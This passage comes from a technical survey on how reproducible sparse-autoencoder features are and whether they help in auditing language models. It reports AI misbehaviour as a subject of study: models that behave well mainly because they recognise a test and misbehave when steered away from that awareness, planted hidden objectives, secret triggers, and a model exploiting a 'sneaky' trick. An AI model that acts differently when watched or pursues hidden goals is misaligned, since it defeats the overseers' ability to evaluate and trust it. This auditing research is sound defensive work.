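The sums raised the score to 0.57. Only 20% of the decoder directions could be written with a single direction from the other seed, which explains why pairing did so badly. A good part of what looks like a different circuit is the same connections expressed in different latents, though a score of 0.57 leaves much of the graph unexplained.

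These scores cover the graph of all the latents. An auditor usually looks at the much smaller part that connects the active latents, so Li tested this part separately. He rebuilt the active part of seed A's graph with a score of 0.85 when he used all of seed B's latents. The score fell to 0.47 when he used only the latents that were active in seed B.

The missing weights mostly belonged to latents just below the selection cutoff. Adding back the tenth of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, which would bring the score to about 0.75. Adding back a random tenth recovered 11%, for a score of about 0.51. If an active latent in seed A corresponds to a sum of three latents in seed B, two of them may be active while the third narrowly misses the cutoff. A graph of the active latents then omits the third and its connections, even though it carries part of the same feature.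 The score fell by a similar amount between two runs with the same starting weights but different training data orders (0.34, compared with 0.38 between seeds).

The cutoff also matters when an auditor tests a circuit by switching off one of its latents. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs for adjacent layers, setting one latent to zero changed the next SAE's selection of latents in 74% to 89% of cases. The latents that entered or left that selection accounted for most of the change in the next layer's values. An ordinary attribution graph omits the latents that enter, because it holds the selection fixed.

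Li's corrected graph selects the latents again after each intervention. On one public pair for Pythia-70M, this cut the median error in predicting the next layer's values from 0.739 to 0.121. But when Li put the predictions back into the model, the corrected graph was worse than the ordinary graph at predicting how the intervention changed the choice between singular and plural verbs. Its average error was 0.285, against 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

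To support a circuit claim, the auditor should therefore look for the same connections in a second dictionary, allowing sums of latents and including latents near the cutoff. The circuit then has to predict how the model's own output changes when the auditor intervenes on the whole group. Li's experiment covers one step between two layers of a very small model, so it doesn't show how much of a long circuit in a large model would carry over.

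### The list is complete

Every kind of instability threatens this claim. Training with a new seed produces new latents, a larger dictionary splits or combines old ones, and absorption makes a general feature's entry on the list incomplete. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, no general theorem proves that the features researchers recover are the unique and complete set for a model.

There is a way to estimate how incomplete a list is. In *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019) study how many new features one more sample would reveal when each feature appears in a sample with its own unknown probability. Applied to SAEs, a sample is a dictionary. If feature $i$ appears with probability $p_i$, the expected number of features that appear in exactly one of $n$ dictionaries is

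$$\sum_i n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

Dividing the number of features seen in only one of the $n$ dictionaries by $n$ gives the expected number of features in one dictionary that the other $n-1$ lack. This is a good estimate of how many new features the next dictionary will add.

In Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs, about 35% of each dictionary's 32,768 latents had no match in the other eight, or about 11,500 per dictionary and 103,000 in total. A tenth dictionary should therefore add roughly 11,500 latents that none of the first nine contained. The true number is probably a little lower, since the unmatched share was still falling, and some of these latents may be arbitrary directions that the model doesn't use. Even so, the list of latents was far from complete after nine runs.

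A low estimate would not prove completeness either, because it covers only features that an SAE of this type and size can find and leaves out anything that always ends up in the reconstruction error. No available check can prove that the list of features is complete, so an auditor should make a narrower claim, such as how much of the model's behaviour the listed features explain on a stated set of inputs.

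### Does instability defeat feature-based auditing?

Many researchers hoped that a full list of features would let them verify statements such as "a model will never lie". Paulo and Belrose observe that this hope seems to presuppose a unique, objective set of features that SAEs can find. The case against feature-based auditing starts from there:

1. An audit has to establish what the model itself represents.
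2. Features can establish this only if they belong to the model and are not products of the SAE.
3. If they belonged to the model, separately trained dictionaries would contain the same features.
4. Separately trained dictionaries contain different features.

It would follow that features cannot establish what the model represents.

The fourth premise is true of only part of a dictionary, since about half of the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 experiment reappeared in nearly every run. The third is false in general. SAEs trained on synthetic data with known features can disagree because training fails to find the correct features. But much of the critic's argument holds without either premise, because an auditor with a single dictionary still can't tell which of its features belong to the model. This weaker point is enough for Choi and colleagues' argument that dependence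 on the seed limits the reliability of SAEs.

One reply is that features can be useful without being unique. Paulo and Belrose take this view themselves, and suggest treating the search for features as a search for useful ways to divide up activation space. This reply works well against the second premise when the auditor claims that a feature is present. The auditor can use a latent from an arbitrary dictionary to find a direction whose removal changes the model's answers, and that change is evidence about the model however the auditor found the direction. The reply doesn't help when the auditor claims that a feature is absent, because that claim depends on what the dictionary would have missed.

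Unstable latents can matter even when masking them does little harm on ordinary text, because that test measures average loss, which can hide a large effect on rare tokens. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 100,000, and removing it there raises the loss by 5, which makes the correct token about 150 times less likely. The average loss rises by only 0.00005, compared with a total of about 3.07 for GPT-2 Small. But if the latent responds to a trigger phrase, someone who knows the phrase can put it in every prompt, so its rarity in ordinary text is weak evidence of how often it will matter.

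This reply is also less reassuring because unstable latents on GPT-2 were often about spelling, and a secret trigger could well be a particular string of characters. That is a reason to keep such latents in an audit, though it doesn't show that a detector for a trigger would be unstable. A proper test would be to train triggers of different rarity into a model, check whether the latents for them recur across seeds, and measure the effect of masking those latents on prompts that contain the triggers.

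The remaining reply is that the regions recur even when the individual latents don't. In support, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs occupy much the same region, and Li carried over far more of a graph with sums of latents than with pairs. An auditor could use a region instead of a latent to remove a feature or trace a circuit.

However, the region that Gerasimov and colleagues found is too large for this. Its effective size is roughly 475 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and even a random direction would have about 62% of its squared length in a flat subspace of that size. We therefore learn very little about a concept from knowing that it lies in the region.

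A smaller region for a single concept would be more useful. To find one, the auditor could collect the latents that respond to test prompts in several runs, identify the few dimensions that contain most of them, and check whether those dimensions also fit the corresponding latents from a held-out run. If removing those dimensions from the model changes its behaviour on the test prompts and leaves other behaviour largely unchanged, the auditor has good evidence that the model uses the information in them, even if no two dictionaries divide the region in the same way.

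## How have audits that used learned features fared?

Auditors have found useful leads with learned features, but the best-supported findings depend on experiments that would work with directions from any source. When labelled examples of a property exist, simple classifiers usually detect it better than SAE features do.

### A planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Sam Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a language model and ran a blind auditing game in which teams tried to find it. The teams' methods included behavioural tests, analysis of the training data, and SAEs.

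SAE-based techniques at first seemed the best available for this kind of search. Marks has since written that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, proved a good baseline in the game. He thinks this mainly shows that training data is easier to understand without interpretability tools than the researchers had realised. An auditor's success with SAE features in the game is therefore weak evidence that the audit required them.

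The game also can't show how much a team's success depended on its particular dictionary unless teams use different ones. If the latent that gave a team its first lead had a reappearance probability of 0.3, seven in ten dictionaries would lack it, and teams using those would need another way to find the objective. Giving some teams only semantic search and the others dictionaries from different seeds would measure how much SAEs contribute and how much that contribution depends on the seed.

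### Features in system cards

In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the new model's abilities and safety tests, used SAE features to study whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests. The researchers compared an early version from post-training with the final model and ranked features by how much their activations had risen. Several of the features that rose most on scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave had labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities". The same rankings included features for word fragments and for colons in data files, so the researchers still had to judge which increases mattered.

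The researchers tested that judgement by steering the model. On 100 prompts that gave it a chance to misbehave, the unsteered model said over 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. The researchers then pushed its activations away from ten SAE features suspected of representing test awareness, and from four contrastive vectors, each the difference between the model's activations on two opposed prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. Every vector reduced talk of tests, and some raised misbehaviour to as much as 8–9%. Steering with ten random SAE features at the same strength had smaller effects on talk of tests and produced no misbehaviour.

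This is good evidence that the model represents something like test awareness and that it affects behaviour. Anthropic repeated the result with contrastive vectors, which need no dictionary. The effect was stronger on an earlier version of the model, but it varied between evaluations, and misbehaviour stayed at zero on one about financial crimes. The four features that had risen during training only weakly predicted which of 1,000 unsteered responses would be misaligned, so they explain little of the ordinary variation in behaviour.

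The feature ranking depends more on the dictionary than the steering result does. Anthropic took a drop in a feature for "mystical"-sounding, harmful AI personas as a sign that the model had become more aligned, but fine-tuning may have moved the concept to other latents. Repeating the ranking with a dictionary trained from another seed would show whether the same concepts rise and fall.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that researchers derived all the test-awareness vectors from contrasting prompts. They used SAE features to compare checkpoints, manually inspecting the features that had changed most. Many of the changes matched the intended improvements, such as more attention to factual accuracy after training for honesty.

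According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, features for backdoors and malware fired while the model exploited a trick it called "sneaky". The SAE analyses covered various early versions of the model, so whether their findings hold for the released version still needs to be checked. In its study of GPT-4o, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used one SAE for all the versions it compared, so it cannot show whether a second SAE would contain the same features.

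### A shared atlas of features

An auditor who trains a new dictionary for every model has to interpret its latents again each time. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose interpreting one dictionary once and reusing it:

1. Train one dictionary on a panel of several models. For a panel of four, an encoder reads all their activations on the same text, $h_1$ to $h_4$, and produces one code $z$. Each panel model $i$ has its own decoder $D_i$, with $\hat{h}_i = D_i z$. Researchers then describe the latents. This dictionary is the atlas.
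2. To audit a new model, run it and the panel on the same text. Keep the encoder fixed and fit only a linear decoder $D_\star$ that predicts the new model's activation $h_\star$ from the panel's code.
3. Subtract the prediction to get the residual,

$$r_\star = h_\star - D_\star z$$

4. Train a second, smaller SAE on the residual to look for features that the atlas does not explain.

The new model's activations are not used to compute $z$. A long vector in $D_\star$ therefore shows that the new model's activations vary with a panel feature, which is weaker than showing that the new model has that feature. Steering provides some further support. When Wu and Che added directions for ten refusal-related latents, refusals of harmful requests rose from 28% to 58% on Mistral 7B and from 74% to 98% on Qwen2.5 7B. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

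In the main test, Wu and Che used a LoRA, a small set of extra weights, to plant each of three objectives in both Mistral and Qwen: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the latents of the second SAE by how much more strongly they fired on transcripts with the objective than on controls. A relevant latent ranked first for every objective in all six runs (three seeds for each model). Each seed had its own set of prompts.

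For comparison, they trained an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder on the Mistral models only:

| Method | Mean rank of the best relevant latent | Median activation ratio, objective to control, for the top six latents | Training for each new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 12 | 9.7 | 400 million tokens |
| Crosscoder with Llama | 9 | 10.7 | 400 million tokens |
| Atlas and residual SAE | 1 | 8.5 | 52,622 tokens, then 360 transcripts |

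The two baselines' top latents separated the transcripts slightly better than the atlas method's, although the baselines usually ranked the relevant latent lower. A large difference in activation therefore isn't enough to identify the objective, and someone still has to read the examples.

Wu and Che credit the better rank to the subtraction, which removes shared patterns that would otherwise take up latents. The training text could also explain the improvement, because the residual SAE learned from the transcripts that displayed the objective. For the dessert brand on Mistral, 9,991 of its 17,056 training tokens came from those transcripts, while most of the baselines' 400 million tokens must have come from elsewhere. Training an equally small SAE on the same transcripts without subtracting the atlas's prediction would show how much the atlas contributes.

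The test also required prompts known to bring out the objective. An auditor who has such prompts already knows what to look for, so the result applies to locating a mechanism rather than discovering a hidden one. Wu and Che acknowledge that three small, synthetic changes do not test objectives that arise naturally.

Steering against the top six directions reduced expression of the objective from 100% to zero. Most of the drop, from 59% to 5%, came between two neighbouring steering strengths. Expression on the control prompts was zero before steering and stayed there. This shows that steering did not introduce the objective, but not that the model's other abilities survived, and Wu and Che caution that answers can become generic.

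Another problem is that the atlas left a large residual, with 0.59 of Mistral's variance and 0.73 of Qwen's unexplained when each was the new model. A second atlas that included Qwen in its panel still left 0.53 of Qwen's variance unexplained, so excluding Qwen accounts for only about 0.20 of the 0.73. Much of the residual may be features that the panel models share but the dictionary failed to capture. Running the same search on each panel model's residual would help show whether a suspicious feature is specific to the new model.

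This matters for the paper's other finding, a group of residual latents in Qwen connected with emergency powers and media restrictions. Steering against them reduced law-and-order framing from 100% to 42% of answers on selected social issues and left 100 unrelated prompts essentially unaffected, so the latents evidently influence the answers. Wu and Che describe the finding as relative to their panel, and a different panel might explain these latents. The audit could also miss a flaw that every panel model shares, because that flaw would look normal.

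Auditors have common features only while they all use the same atlas. Wu and Che never compare latent numbers between their two atlases, since each has its own coordinate system. Training an atlas on a new panel therefore brings back the problem of matching latents.

### Do SAE features detect properties better than linear probes?

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well SAE features detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, which included new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They had expected a classifier limited to a few SAE latents to ignore accidental patterns and therefore perform better on the new examples.

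An ordinary linear probe generalized better than the probes that used SAE latents. It scored 0.999 on the new examples, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. Probes with a single latent could not fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but noticeably worse on new kinds. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

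This result did not depend on one dictionary. Smith and colleagues tried the public SAEs, SAEs trained from scratch on chat data and several ways of fine-tuning, and found little systematic difference among the versions trained on chats. SAE reconstruction also loses relevant information. On familiar prompts, a linear probe trained on the public SAE's reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations, but on new prompts it scored 0.048 lower. After these and similar results elsewhere, the team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research.

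Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on a broader set of 113 classification tasks. For each task they chose the best method on validation data, then checked whether including SAE probes among the options improved test performance. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also brought no average gain when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. They often did worse than ordinary probes when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples.

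Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results on Llama 3.1 8B with a different type of SAE. Varying the dictionary size from about 16,000 to a million latents made little difference. SAEs with more active latents gave better probes, but dictionaries from different seeds agree more when fewer latents are active. An auditor who chooses the sparsity that gives the best classifier may therefore get less reproducible features.

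Marks objects that such comparisons do not test whether an SAE has decomposed the activations correctly. Even a perfect SAE might not give better classifiers, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses. Synthetic data avoids this problem, since the features are known. On the 4,096 most common features in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), linear probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in other synthetic data. At least part of the gap between probes and SAEs therefore comes from the SAEs.

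*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* reports a similar gap in a physics model. A linear probe predicted errors in estimated direction with a score of 0.925, on the same scale as the DeepMind test, but no individual SAE latent passed the tests for that property. An auditor who searched only the latents would have missed this information.

A linear probe needs labelled examples, which an auditor may not have for an unexpected problem. Marks gives another case where labels are hard to obtain, in which a model that reports what it believes and one that reports what it thinks a person believes may give identical answers on all the available data. A readable dictionary might let the auditor tell the two models apart.

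SAE features can also reveal problems in the labelled data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their harmless and harmful prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training the probes, which helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods, such as examining the text on which a linear probe fires most strongly, could reveal similar problems.

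### Are probes stable?

A probe can avoid the randomness of SAE training. For labelled examples with average activations $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, the simplest direction is

$$d = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

This calculation has no random starting weights, so the same examples always give the same direction. Logistic regression with a squared penalty on its weights also has only one solution for a given dataset, apart from small numerical errors. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares linear and SAE probes with another training-free method, which scores an activation by its cosine with the average positive example minus its cosine with the average negative one.

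Training a probe on an SAE's latents can still introduce some variation. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports noise between seeds of about 0.3 percentage points in probe accuracy on eight tasks. Two equally accurate probes can point in different directions, so this figure does not measure how much the directions vary.

The choice of examples matters more than the seed. A probe trained on the uncorrected harmful-intent data could have learned to detect question marks in every run. In the Opus 4.6 study, Anthropic tried four contrastive vectors for test awareness, and only the one that contrasted testing with conversation clearly increased misaligned behaviour. An auditor who had tried only one of the other three might have concluded that test awareness hardly affected the model.

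The two system cards also allow a rough comparison between models. Both used a vector computed from the same pair of sentences, one introducing a fictional scenario and the other a real one. In automated audits of Sonnet 4.5, steering against this vector was among the interventions that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. It had much less effect in similar audits of Opus 4.6. The steering strengths and audit settings differed, so the comparison does not prove that the models use the contrast differently. But it suggests that an auditor should repeat causal tests on every new model, even when the method for computing the direction stays the same. These tests are easy to repeat for a probe because the auditor can compute a new direction from the same labelled examples.

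Other methods describe activations without labels or a sparse dictionary. *ICA Lens* (2026) uses independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible, and tests them on two of the SAEBench tasks. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a method that turns activations into text. On 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, the descriptions suggested that Claude was aware of being tested, compared with under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. This method has no latents to match, but the model that writes the descriptions is also trained, so a second model trained from another seed would be a useful check.

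False positives can also accumulate in methods of this kind. In the Opus 4.6 study, Anthropic used a related tool, an activation oracle, to describe activations at 50 tokens per transcript, and counted a transcript as test-aware if any description mentioned a test. If the model were never aware of being tested, but each description had an independent 2% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 64% of transcripts would still be counted as test-aware ($1 - 0.98^{50}$). The drop Anthropic observed after steering is therefore more informative than the absolute rate.

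### Which practices have support?

Researchers have tested parts of most recommended practices, but seldom in a complete audit:

| Practice | What researchers have tested | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Use several seeds | Whether a latent's role recurs in four dictionaries for the neutrino model | Measuring whether auditors with several dictionaries find more hidden objectives |
| Use several dictionary sizes | Classification on 113 tasks, where size mattered little | Choosing sizes for a search without labels |
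| Test causal effects against random directions | Steering for test awareness in two Claude models | Repeating the test with corresponding latents from another dictionary |
| Hold out new kinds of case | Harmful-intent detection, where the new kinds exposed most of the SAE probes' weakness | Doing the same for rare behaviour in real use |
| Report groups of latents or subspaces | Rebuilding attribution graphs across seeds, and steering with groups of latents | Removing one concept's region as defined by different seeds and comparing the effects |

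Testing on held-out cases and running causal tests are the best-supported practices, because they have changed conclusions or ruled out simpler explanations. Several training seeds are clearly needed to measure reproducibility, but nobody has yet shown how much they improve an auditor's chance of finding a real problem.

A good benchmark score is no substitute for checking results on a second seed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that SAEs can do well on functional tests without having reproducible features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers a practical example for classification, averaging results over five SAE seeds and reselecting the latents within each training split so that the validation examples do not influence the choice.

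Wu and Che propose a standard report for each finding that lists the claim, the latents and their strongest examples, the behavioural evidence, the intervention and its side effects, and the models, text and layer examined. Their template has no entry for the seed, the dictionary size or the number of dictionaries searched. Adding these would help a second auditor tell a feature that appeared in nine out of ten dictionaries from one that appeared when only one dictionary was trained.
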